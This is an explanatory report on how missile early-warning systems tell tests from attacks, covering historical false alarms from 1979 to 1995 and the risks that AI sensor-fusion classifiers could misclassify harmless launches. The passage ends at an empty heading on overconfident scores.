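# Launch notification, hotlines and shared early warning as protection against AI misreading a missile test

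## How does a missile warning system tell an attack from a test?

An early-warning system is the network of satellites, radars, computers and people that a state uses to detect missile launches and judge whether they are an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union built such systems during the Cold War, Russia inherited the Soviet one, and China is building its own. These systems detect many launches that threaten nobody, because nuclear-armed states test their missiles and the rockets that carry satellites into orbit have the same kind of hot exhaust. Staff at Buckley, the Colorado base that runs the US warning satellites, detect between six and 20 missiles on a quiet shift, according to Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. During a regional war the count can reach hundreds in a day. Identifying a launch is harder than detecting it.

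That decision can go wrong in two ways. A phantom alarm is a warning of attack when no missile has flown. Misclassification is mistaking a real but harmless launch, such as a test or a space launch, for an attack.

States have tried to make misclassification less likely through confidence-building measures, which lower mistrust or the risk of accident without limiting weapons. In a launch notification, a state tells others the time window, the launch area and the direction or impact area before it launches. A hotline is a direct communication link that leaders or militaries keep ready for crises. Under shared early warning, states give each other data from their own early-warning systems. People still do most of the interpreting, but militaries have begun to use AI to combine data from different sensors. It is unclear how well these older measures would protect such systems from misclassifying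 a launch.

### One missile, minute by minute

Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, reconstructed the American procedure in detail in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). He gives a timeline from the launch of a Russian land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) to its arrival 27 to 30 minutes later.

About one minute after launch, a US satellite detects the missile's plume in infrared light. The engines burn for four to seven minutes, during which the satellite sends data to several command posts. These include NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attack on North America, and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. Software turns the data into an event report with an estimate of the missile's type, launch point and heading. The estimate is better when two satellites view the plume from different angles, because their lines of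 sight fix its position in three dimensions.

By minute four, the warning teams must state their confidence that North America faces a nuclear missile threat: none, medium or high. The engines may still be burning then, so the missile may not have settled on its final course. If the answer is medium or high, officers notify the president between minutes four and nine and call advisers into a conference. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers take part, and the head of Strategic Command explains the options for retaliation, but the president alone decides.

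That briefing on options comes at minute nine or ten in Blair's account. Ground radars detect the missile in mid-flight only between minutes 10 and 15, so a president could hear about ways to retaliate before a radar has confirmed anything. The radars can't detect the missile until it climbs above their horizon. They then measure its position and speed directly, and because the missile is coasting by then, computers can predict much more exactly where it will land.

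The president has until about minute 17 to choose. Transmitting the order takes a few more minutes, and US ICBMs leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27.

Blair's timetable leaves roughly seven minutes for deliberation. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three minutes at best, while an issue brief from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives a ceiling of twelve. The estimates differ mostly because of how much of the half-hour goes to checking the warning and launching the missiles. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study ordered by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) argue that leaders would go back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing responses rather than move steadily towards a launch, and that a president can always wait. The president does have the authority to wait, but waiting past about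 minute 20 means giving up the option of firing the threatened missiles.

A submarine attack can leave less time for all of this. Most estimates give a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) about 10 to 15 minutes of flight if the submarine fires from fairly close by, and a flatter path takes less time. In *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, Gronlund and Wright (1992) calculated that such flights could be about as short as the time a country needs to launch its own ICBMs. A 1975 report by the research organisation RAND, published by the National Security Archive (2019), put that launch time at about seven minutes, from the president's decision until US missiles had reached high altitude. On Blair's timetable, a warhead on a flatter path could arrive before the president's briefing had begun.

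### The features that separate a test from an attack

A 2011 US Strategic Command instruction, which Hayes obtained through a freedom-of-information request, divides missile warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Newer rules may have replaced it. Discrimination means using features such as heading and location to separate launches that threaten US interests from those that do not. The instruction counts a missile as a threat if it could endanger North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, US forces or allies. A separate "domestic" category covers launches planned beforehand by the United States or Canada and scheduled foreign launches that use their test ranges. Advance knowledge therefore already affects how American officers classify launches, at least those their own side scheduled.

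The number of missiles is probably the crudest clue. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how Soviet warning computers graded alarms by size, from "a single target" through "a group of targets" to "a massive launch". A lone missile makes little sense as the start of a nuclear war, because it would leave the victim's forces almost untouched. But tests can also involve several missiles. In December 2024, China fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre into the west of the country, according to the Pentagon assessment summarised in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026).

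The launch site also helps, since an attack on another state's missile force would probably come from operational silo fields and a test usually comes from somewhere else. China's Pacific test of September 2024, for example, flew from Hainan Island. But trucks and submarines can launch missiles from many places, so an unfamiliar launch point proves little. Heading and predicted impact point matter most. A missile that will fall in an empty stretch of ocean is not aimed at a city, whatever its type. But the prediction is weakest in the first minutes, when a test and an attack can share a heading and the warning teams must give their first answer.

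Human analysts also weigh the international situation when they judge whether a warning is credible, and Chambers and colleagues count this among the safeguards. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that machines may be good at detecting launches and still lack the political and military context for judging them. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, objects that context can be unreliable, because relations between states can worsen within days and a severe enough alarm changes the context by itself. In a crisis, the political context that would normally reassure an analyst makes an attack seem more likely.

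### Dual phenomenology

US procedure also follows a rule called dual phenomenology, under which two sensors working on different physical principles must confirm an attack before anyone treats it as real. The usual pair is an infrared satellite and a radar. Podvig (2002) explains in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that the satellite detects radiation from the missile's plume, while the radar sends out a signal and detects the reflection. Sunlight glinting off clouds might fool an infrared sensor, but it will not produce a radar echo.

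The two-sensor rule gives strong protection against alarms when there is no missile. It gives much less protection against mistaking a test for an attack, because a test missile has a real plume and returns a real radar echo, so both sensors will correctly confirm that a missile is in the air. The radar still helps by tracking the missile more accurately, which improves the forecast of where it will land.

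The United States is the clearest case of a state that applies the rule, because its official documents describe it. Podvig (1994) found that the Soviet system was designed to follow the same principle but did not fully do so in practice, because its radar network was never complete. Russia has since filled many of the gaps in that network, and the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's page *Early warning* lists most of the country's warning radars as operational in 2026. Russia's satellite coverage is weaker. Four satellites may have been working in January 2026, but reliable detection would probably take ten.

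Analysts disagree about whether China requires two separate sensors to agree that an attack is under way. The Pentagon believes that China's infrared satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes, and that large radars can probably corroborate it. Korda reads this as a system that would work much like the American and Russian ones. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, accept that China has the sensors but doubt that it has such a rule. They point out that Chinese technical papers concentrate on merging sensor data into a single fast verdict, which makes it harder to check whether two separate sensors agreed. They concede that nobody outside can be very confident either way. Satellite photographs can help establish that China has both kinds of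 sensor, but a rule about how officers must use them leaves little public evidence.

### Launch on warning

A misread test matters most to a state that might launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before the incoming warheads explode. The appeal of this policy is that missiles in fixed silos cannot move out of the way, so firing them is the only way to avoid losing them in the attack. According to Podvig's 2006 article, the policy requires procedures that favour a quick response, and it leaves leaders with little information beyond what the warning system provides. He also explains why a mistaken warning is harder to catch than, for instance, an unauthorised launch by a rogue crew. Engineers can design locks against a rogue crew because its actions look abnormal, but after a false or misread warning the whole command system behaves exactly as it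 would in a real attack.

The United States keeps the option of launching its missiles before an incoming attack lands, but says it does not rely on it. Radars alone once gave about 15 minutes' notice, and warning satellites made launching in time much more practical in the early 1970s, according to the National Security Archive. A critique from the Carter administration said that a president could decide within minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." Chambers and colleagues think the pressure to fire early would be high only during a massive strike on US nuclear forces. If a few missiles were heading for a few silos, hundreds of other ICBMs would remain, along with the submarines and bombers. By that reasoning, a single test that looked like an attack should not provoke an American launch. This assumes that leaders would reason the same way with only minutes to decide,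 and nobody has had to test that assumption.

Russia's position is less clear. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies among the conditions that allow nuclear use. Global Zero's *A Closer Look At Russia's Nuclear Doctrine* treats similar wording in the 2020 version as confirmation of a launch-on-warning posture. Dvorkin's *Stabilizing Decisions* (2015) urged the Russian and American presidents to give up launch on warning and stop exercising it, which implies that both forces were practising it.

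Podvig disputes this conclusion in a 2025 paper. He argues that Soviet leaders had too little warning time to depend on it, because they had no radars far beyond their own territory and satellites could not make up for this. Their procedure therefore had two stages. After an alarm, the leadership could issue a preliminary command, which made a launch physically possible without ordering one. The General Staff then waited for confirmation of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig thinks the same geography limits Russia's warning time today, and he suspects that the doctrine is worded partly to keep an attacker guessing. His evidence on the Soviet period is mostly memoirs and interviews, and he admits that present-day practice may differ. If he is right, a test misread by Moscow would be less dangerous than the doctrine implies, though the alarm could still move Russian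 forces one step closer to firing.

China's posture appears to be still taking shape. The Pentagon describes a Chinese "early warning counterstrike" that it considers similar to launch on warning. A Chinese document quoted by the Miami Herald mentions only improving "strategic early warning" and "rapid response", which is compatible with the Pentagon's reading but does not commit China to firing before impact. Britain and France have less reason to adopt such a posture because their nuclear forces rely mainly on submarines that are hard to find.

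### False positives and false negatives

In missile warning, a false positive is a report of an attack when there is none, including phantom alarms and misclassified tests. A false negative is a real attack that the system misses or its operators dismiss. With the same sensors and data, reducing one kind of error increases the other.

Suppose software scores every launch from 0 to 100 for how closely it resembles an attack. Harmless launches score from 10 to 60, and attacks score from 40 to 100. If the alarm sounds at 40, it catches every attack but also goes off for each test that scores between 40 and 60. Raising the threshold to just above 60 prevents those false alarms, but the system then mistakes an attack that scores 50 for a test. As long as the two ranges overlap, no threshold avoids both errors. The Strategic Command instruction likewise states that the rate of anomalous reports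 is adjustable, but the potential for them "can never be eliminated."

Better information can reduce the overlap between what a test looks like and what an attack looks like. A second sensor does this, but analysts must spend minutes waiting for its data. Reliable knowledge that a test is due could also help, because analysts would then expect a launch that would otherwise look suspicious.

States differ in how much certainty they require before treating a launch as an attack. US commanders in the field accept more false reports in exchange for speed because they face short-range missiles with very short flight times, while the rules for warning of an attack on the American homeland require "unambiguous" information. Chambers and colleagues worry about both a launch on false warning and a president who cannot act in time. Chinese specialists may lean further towards speed. Richter and Tom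 cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI whose authors, unlike American analysts, worried mainly about false negatives. Technical writings are weak evidence of how officers on duty would behave, but they do indicate which error the engineers were trying to fix.

In peacetime, American operators must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, to send out a regional missile warning. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce the requirement to one.

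## What caused past false alarms, and could advance notice have prevented them?

Officers rule out most false indications long before anyone sends out a warning. In the late 1970s, American officers did this in telephone conferences between four command posts: NORAD in Colorado, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, its backup in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which then ran the bombers and ICBMs. Duty officers opened a Missile Display Conference when sensor data looked odd. The next stage, a Threat Assessment Conference, brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and started the first steps to protect the forces. The president would join only at the last stage, a Missile Attack Conference.

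After a run of alarms, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that there were 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and another 78 about a possible threat to North America. In the first half of 1980, there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about a possible threat. Four incidents in those 18 months led to a Threat Assessment Conference, and nobody had ever called a Missile Attack Conference.

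The satellites recognised a missile by comparing its heat with that of earlier Soviet launches, and other events in the atmosphere or on the ground can look similar. In these routine cases, duty officers opened a conference to rule such events out. They also held one when technicians moved or reconfigured a sensor, because that could produce strange readings. Duty officers had to assess real launches too. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that the Soviet Union carried out about 50 to 60 test launches a year. Officers quickly dismissed most of them because the missiles were flying in a harmless direction. A few looked threatening for long enough that SAC alerted its bomber crews or had them start their engines.

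The routine totals exclude computer faults. NORAD kept no record of them before June 1980, and its spokesmen guessed that they happened two or three times a year. Yet false computer data caused two of the four Threat Assessment Conferences. Space debris caused another, and only the fourth involved a missile in flight.

### Alarms with no missile behind them

The debris alarm came on 3 October 1979, when a radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles reported a launch off the coast of Oregon after detecting a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. Odom told Brzezinski that the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M.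 Phone Call* (2022). A launch notification would not have helped, because nobody had just launched anything, but a forecast of the falling debris might have. NORAD's own space tracking centre was responsible for such forecasts, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

Five weeks later, on 9 November, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 submarine missiles. The computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software simulating an attack was running as a test of NORAD's computers, and its output somehow crossed into the live warning display. This corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody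 could reproduce the exact failure.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) passes on Brown's explanation to Carter. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon received some satellite and radar data directly, not through NORAD, and within 60 seconds they noticed that it did not fit the mass attack shown on the screens. The conference judged the warning spurious in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to reach its own assessment. By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, which did not have the president on board.

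The danger may have felt much closer to those on the telephone. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski with news of about 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story years later, so the details are less reliable than the timings in Brown's memorandum.

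Brown assured Carter that a new rule had made a repeat impossible: nobody could connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating it and warning everyone beforehand. Test data nevertheless entered the live system twice in March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March, a computer at a radar site that was not yet in service mistook a simulated target for a real one. The next day, an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly and sent out simulated data as real. This time all the participants had received 72 hours' notice of the exercise, warning lights were on at NORAD, and the command posts shared an open telephone line. They recognised the mistake immediately. Advance notice can therefore help with a phantom alarm, but only when the state that runs the warning system tells its own officers about its own exercises.

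### The failed chip of 1980

The next false alarms came from messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to test the communication lines. These messages had the same format as an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled them began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the backup centre's screen briefly showed 9,000. Nobody reacted, though NORAD began a technical investigation. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but SAC still sent its bomber crews to start their engines within two minutes. The Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, reports that SAC's screen showed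 2,020 ICBMs six minutes after the first false reading. It also reports that six minutes later the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine missiles, and then 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed.

Hart and Goldwater report that officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the numbers were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the figures followed no sensible pattern, and the screens at different posts disagreed. The incident still lasted more than half an hour. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a Threat Assessment Conference, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off as a result.

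NORAD's own screen never showed the false numbers, so its officers could not see what their system was sending to everyone else. The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. SAC took 17 minutes to end that alert, although NORAD had immediately said it had no confidence in the displays.

The senators concluded that the human part of the system had "correctly evaluated" the false data, but they also asked whether officers distracted by stray data could still deal with a real attack. Podvig is more critical in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). He finds that NORAD reported at 2:28 a.m. that no sensor had detected anything and judged the data false at 2:40, yet the Pentagon's duty officer escalated the conference at 2:49. The senators accepted that he did this to end the incident and make sure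 everyone knew there was no threat, an explanation Podvig calls "way too generous". He thinks the officers followed their checklists and gave too much weight to a screen that their own sensor data contradicted. He asks readers to imagine an AI-generated assessment in place of the numbers on the screen. A call to NORAD might not settle the matter if its officers did not know how the software had reached its result.

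After June 1980, the line check no longer looked like an attack report, NORAD's officers got a display of what they were transmitting, and under most conditions SAC's duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. GAO told Congress in 1985 that fixing the chip, the test procedures and the test facilities had cost more than $16 million.

### Sunlight over Montana, 1983

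In the American cases, command staff could check a suspicious screen against working sensors. The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to check because the sensor itself was wrong. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a bunker south of Moscow where staff had to validate warnings from a new satellite system. The system had entered service in late 1982, before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Shortly after midnight it reported the launch of an American ICBM, then four more.

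Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out the probable cause from the geometry. At the time of the alarm, the satellite, the ICBM base at Malmstrom in Montana and the sun were in a straight line. High clouds over the base, if there were any, would have reflected sunlight directly into the satellite's infrared sensors. Soviet designers had chosen the satellite's shallow viewing angle to keep out such background light. The explanation is partly a guess about the weather, but it fits the Soviet response. The next year, Moscow apparently began using a second satellite that viewed the missile fields from a different angle.

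Petrov judged the alarm false because he reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* records that he also distrusted the satellites and that the ground radars showed nothing unusual. But radars detect an ICBM only well into its flight, so at first they could not rule out an attack.

His decision was sound, but the popular story that he alone prevented a nuclear war overstates his role. At least three levels of command stood above his centre, and in Podvig's account of Soviet procedure, the General Staff waited for nuclear explosions before firing, so there were several points at which the alarm could have failed to lead to a launch. Still, the computers were automatically sending the alarm up that chain, and Petrov did not know how his superiors would respond.

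Launch notification could not have prevented the alarms of 1979, 1980 or 1983, because no missiles had been launched. A faulty American chip caused the 1980 alarm, and in 1983 the Soviet warning system reported American launches that had not happened. Checks against other sensors exposed the errors in 1979 and 1980, while in 1983 Petrov judged the alarm false because it did not fit how he expected a war to begin.

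### Real launches that looked threatening

The only Threat Assessment Conference that involved a real launch took place in mid-March 1980. Soviet forces fired submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, for training. Hart and Goldwater count four missiles, but Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, mentions only two. One of them produced an unusual "threat fan", the area where a missile might land given what the sensors have measured. The fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. SAC changed its readiness, and the president's command aircraft began to roll. Five minutes after the conference opened, officers established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

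This was a brief but clear misclassification, and the error was in the early forecast of where the missile might go. A notice that gave the launch area and named Kamchatka as the impact area would have given officers a harmless explanation as soon as the fan appeared. They would still have had to watch the missile until its track confirmed the notice, but they would have known where in the fan to expect it.

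In January 2022, an unannounced North Korean ballistic missile test caused a similar alarm. CNN reported that the first American readings suggested the missile might reach Alaska's Aleutian Islands or California. Aviation authorities held departures at some West Coast airports for less than 15 minutes. NORAD withdrew the assessment within minutes, and the missile fell into the sea far from the United States. If North Korea had announced an impact area, officers could have checked the early readings against it, though they might reasonably have hesitated to trust the announcement. Advance notice is impossible for accidental launches, such as the BrahMos cruise missile that India fired into Pakistan two months later.

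### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

Norway gave advance notice of the launch that led to the best-known misclassification. On the morning of 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII, a four-stage rocket 21 metres tall, from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. According to The Independent, it flew about 1,500 km and fell into the sea off Spitsbergen as planned.

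Russian radars had detected the rocket, and their computers classified it as a combat missile. Its path resembled that of a Trident, an American submarine missile. A lone missile is normally reassuring, but Russian officers had reason to worry that a single warhead exploding high above the atmosphere might blind their radars and open the way for a larger attack. FAS's *Strategic Command and Control* suggests that this fear may have influenced the duty general who sent the alert to the highest levels. Estimates of how long the episode lasted range from a few minutes to around half an hour. The crews resolved it by tracking the rocket until they could tell it was heading for Spitsbergen, away from Russia.

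How dangerous the incident was depends largely on whether the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, and what he was asked to do if it did. He said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) presents competing accounts. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age." Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control specialist, wrote that he believed Yeltsin's commanders had told him he had to launch. But officers at the warning station told the newspaper *Izvestia* that they had quickly established that the rocket was harmless. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, accepted that the alert reached the briefcase but wrote that it reportedly never reached the missile launch crews.

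Podvig rates the danger of the episode at 3 out of 10. He argues that the Russian system is not designed to fire in response to a single missile, and he thinks the alarm probably went no further than the command centre of the early-warning army. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day. Russia had reasons to publicise such a scene, because the war in Chechnya had damaged its military reputation and the branches of its forces were competing for control of the warning system.

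Podvig was less sure earlier. Ten years after the launch, he wrote in a PONARS Eurasia memo, *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command. Moscow has never officially disclosed the details, and Podvig relies partly on conversations with people who knew the system. Even so, his case is stronger than Cirincione's, which rests on a belief about private advice. The computers mistook a research rocket for a weapon, but there is little evidence that Russia came close to firing.

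Norway's Foreign Ministry had written to countries in the region, including Russia, about scientific launches planned for January and February. Yury Fokin, a department head at the Russian Foreign Ministry, said the announcement had gone to the Defence Ministry twice, on 28 and 30 December, according to The Moscow Times' *Ministry Warned, Twice*. Fokin was defending his ministry against blame, but he gave exact dates and said Norway had followed the usual procedures. However, the Jamestown Foundation says the information apparently never reached the missile force's command centre, and in a widely repeated account, it was lost in the Russian bureaucracy.

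Another possibility is that the Defence Ministry registered the letter but nobody noticed that this rocket was much larger than its predecessors. Sending notices to more people would be less likely to fix that. Norway had launched more than 600 rockets from Andøya without trouble, so a clerk or an officer could easily have assumed this one was routine. One Russian newspaper also reported that the notice gave the place but not the time, because the launch depended on the weather. A duty officer who knew only that some rocket would fly during those two months would have had a weak basis for dismissing a track that looked like a Trident.

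Norway's notice could have helped, because there was a real rocket for it to explain, but it needed to reach the people judging the radar track in a form they could use. Their computer appears to have classified the rocket from its flight path, and a letter in a ministry file could not change that classification. A crew who had read the letter would still have had to connect it with the object on the screen and overrule the computer.

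## How could AI that combines sensor data mistake a test for an attack?

The Russian computers that misread the Norwegian rocket in 1995 apparently went by its flight path alone. Militaries now want software that combines data from satellites, radars and other sources, and that learns from past examples what a threatening launch looks like. Combining data this way, known as sensor fusion, produces a single judgement that may hide what each sensor reported.

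Much of the newer software uses neural networks, which learn patterns from examples. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, contrasts them with older rules-based software, which gives consistent answers because it follows the same rules every time. It is much harder to find out why a neural network gave a particular answer, and an officer who doubts that answer may have only minutes to do so.

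### From detections to a score

An infrared satellite detects a hot point, then another slightly further east a few seconds later. If software judges that both points come from the same object, it joins them into a track, a record of where the object was at each moment. It does the same with the radar data, puts all the tracks on a common clock and map, and looks for tracks from different sensors that belong to the same missile. This is fairly easy with one missile in the air. During a salvo, the software might join one missile's plume to another's heading, and every later step would then be based on a missile that does not exist.

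The software then extracts features, which are measurable characteristics of the object. A satellite can measure the brightness of the plume and how long the engines burn. A radar can measure speed, heading, the strength of the echo and how the echo varies as the object spins.

A classifier turns these features into a judgement. Engineers train it on launches labelled as tests or attacks, adjusting its internal settings until its answers mostly match the labels. Given a new launch, it might produce a score of 0.93 for "attack" and 0.07 for "test". If the attack score is above a set threshold, the system raises an alarm.

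Engineers can combine sensor data early or late in this process. *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) describes three levels. Signal-level fusion merges the raw measurements before any analysis, which usually takes a lot of communication capacity if the sensors are far apart. Feature-level fusion extracts features from each sensor's data separately and gives them all to one classifier. In decision-level fusion, each sensor has its own classifier, and a fusion centre combines their conclusions. Engineers can change the rule for combining conclusions without retraining the classifiers, as *Comparative Study of Decision-Level Fusion Strategies for Multi-Sensor CNN-Based Bearing Fault Diagnosis* explains for machines that detect worn bearings.

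Suppose a satellite picks up a faint plume and a radar picks up a faint echo from the same place, each too weak to cause an alarm. Software that merges the raw data may detect a real missile because the signals coincide, while separate classifiers for each sensor might both miss it. Now suppose a fault in the satellite produces a bright plume where there is none. If a single classifier takes in both data streams, the false plume may outweigh the radar data. If each sensor has its own classifier, an officer can see that the radar result disagrees with the satellite result. Disagreements of that kind exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

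Wei and colleagues tested decision-level fusion on simulated data. Five radars tracked a single missile flight for 280 seconds of its coast through space, and software sorted the objects into warheads, heavy decoys, light decoys and debris. The researchers tried nine kinds of classifier. On average, the best single radar was right 88% of the time, and the best method of fusing the five radars' results was right 97% of the time. With one simple classifier, however, a different fusion method scored 79%, compared with 90% for the best radar alone.

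The accuracy figures are probably too high. The researchers cut the flight into overlapping slices and divided them at random between training and testing, so the software was tested on slices it had partly seen in training. They also acknowledge that a fair assessment would need many trajectories. Even a classifier with a perfect score would not distinguish a missile test from an attack, since a test missile can carry a dummy warhead with the same shape and motion as a live one.

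### What two sensors lose when one model reads both

Dual phenomenology, the rule that two different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack, works best when the sensors' errors are independent. Suppose a satellite and a radar each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 events. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same event once in a million events (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). If the radar errs in a tenth of the cases where the satellite does, both will be wrong once in 10,000 events (1/1,000 × 1/10), even though neither sensor has become less accurate. In a network that judged 10,000 events a year, joint false alarms would then occur about once a year instead of once a century.

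Errors from two kinds of sensor are plausibly independent for many phantom alarms, which usually come from only one kind. Independence is much less plausible for a real test, because both sensors correctly detect it and any error must come from interpreting the data. Two teams working separately might interpret the data differently, but if one model interprets both streams, a gap in its training affects both interpretations.

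Fusing the data completely leaves only one error rate, with no second rate to multiply it by. A good fused model should make fewer mistakes than either sensor alone, because it has more information. But if it also raised a false alarm once in 1,000 events, the imaginary network would have ten false alarms a year. The rule would still appear to be satisfied, because an officer could truthfully say that a satellite and a radar had both contributed to the warning. The model might even have learned in training to rely mostly on the satellite, so that the radar data would hardly change its answer.

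Keeping the classifiers' verdicts separate helps only if the classifiers differ, because two classifiers trained on the same simulated launches are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

### Few real launches to learn from

A classifier needs many examples of what it has to recognise. Nobody has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack, so engineers have to simulate one or use data from conventional wars. Messmer adds that there is little data from nuclear crises either, and that a system trained on other crises could miss or misinterpret signals in a nuclear one.

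Data on harmless launches is also scarcer than it seems. In *Machine Learning for Launch Assessment*, research funded by the US Air Force, Dichter (2021) built a tool that classifies a rocket from its altitude and speed. The data came from public webcasts of 122 launches, of which 100 were by one manufacturer and only nine were suborbital, meaning the rocket did not reach orbit. The tool compared a short segment of a new flight with every recorded one, stretching or squeezing the timing to find the best fit. The best version classified the flight by a vote among its three closest matches, giving extra weight to rare categories.

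Dichter tested this by repeatedly removing one launch from the collection and having the tool classify part of it, 100,000 times in all. The tool got the rocket family wrong in about 12% of trials and the destination wrong in about as many. It did much better on suborbital flights, recognising 98% from a single reading and all of them after 20 seconds. That could help to tell a space launch from a missile, but not a missile test from an attack, because both are suborbital. The 100,000 trials also reused the same nine flights.

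Dichter's explanation for the errors applies to warning systems too. When a launch follows an uncommon path, the records contain no close match, so the software relies on less similar launches and is more likely to be wrong. Something similar seems to have happened in 1995, when the Norwegian rocket was larger than its predecessors and the nearest match was a Trident missile.

Proving that a classifier was reliable would also take a long time. Engineers would need to see it classify roughly 3,000 harmless launches without a mistake to be about 95% confident that it mistakes fewer than one in 1,000 for an attack. At the Soviet rate of 50 to 60 tests a year that Brown reported to Carter, this would take more than half a century. Space launches would add to the total, but they are not the launches most likely to cause confusion.

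Engineers therefore turn to simulated data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Infrared dynamic scene generation of rocket plume observed by satellite*, calculated a rocket's climb and the radiation from its exhaust, then placed the plume over ground images that a neural network had produced from real satellite data. They offered the results as data for research on detection and tracking. Ouyang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Research on infrared point target recognition method*, used simulated images from a high-orbit warning satellite to recognise exhaust flames at different temperatures. At that distance a launch is only a point of light, which gives a classifier little information.

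Simulation can supply thousands of examples, including attacks, but all of them follow the assumptions of the people who built the simulator. If those people left out some kind of cloud reflection, or guessed wrongly how an enemy would begin a war, a classifier trained on the examples will learn the same mistake. Testing it on more scenes from the same simulator won't expose the problem.

### New missiles and unusual paths

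States first fly new missiles in tests, so the launches that least resemble those on record are often harmless. A classifier is also most likely to misjudge these launches.

A classifier with a fixed list of categories has to put every new object into one of them unless its designers add a way to answer "unknown". *Study on Method for Simultaneously Tracking and Classifying Ballistic Missile*, a Chinese paper, describes a way to identify a missile while its engines are still burning by comparing its motion with an intelligence database of known types. A missile that is missing from the database may be identified as the known type whose flight is most similar. *The Design of the 1D CNN–GRU Network Based on the RCS* (2023), a South Korean study, reported 99.5% accuracy in sorting missiles by their radar echoes, but that figure measures how well the network separates the categories it was given,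 not how it handles a missile outside them.

An unusual trajectory can mislead the software even when the missile is familiar. North Korea has often fired long-range missiles almost straight up so that they land nearby, and submarines can fire theirs on a flattened path. The best evidence that a test is harmless is the forecast of where the missile will land, which depends on the missile coasting along a predictable curve. Hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, can manoeuvre instead of following such a curve. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) trained neural networks to predict a weaving flight, but the trajectory was simulated. Even a very good forecast could not rule out a later turn towards a city.

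Such a mistake is more likely in a crisis, because states move launchers and hold exercises when they feel threatened. A test that would look routine in a quiet month then becomes part of a combination of signals that the classifier has rarely or never processed. The software also can't take into account that the launching state announced the flight unless someone feeds launch notices into it.

### Overconfident scores

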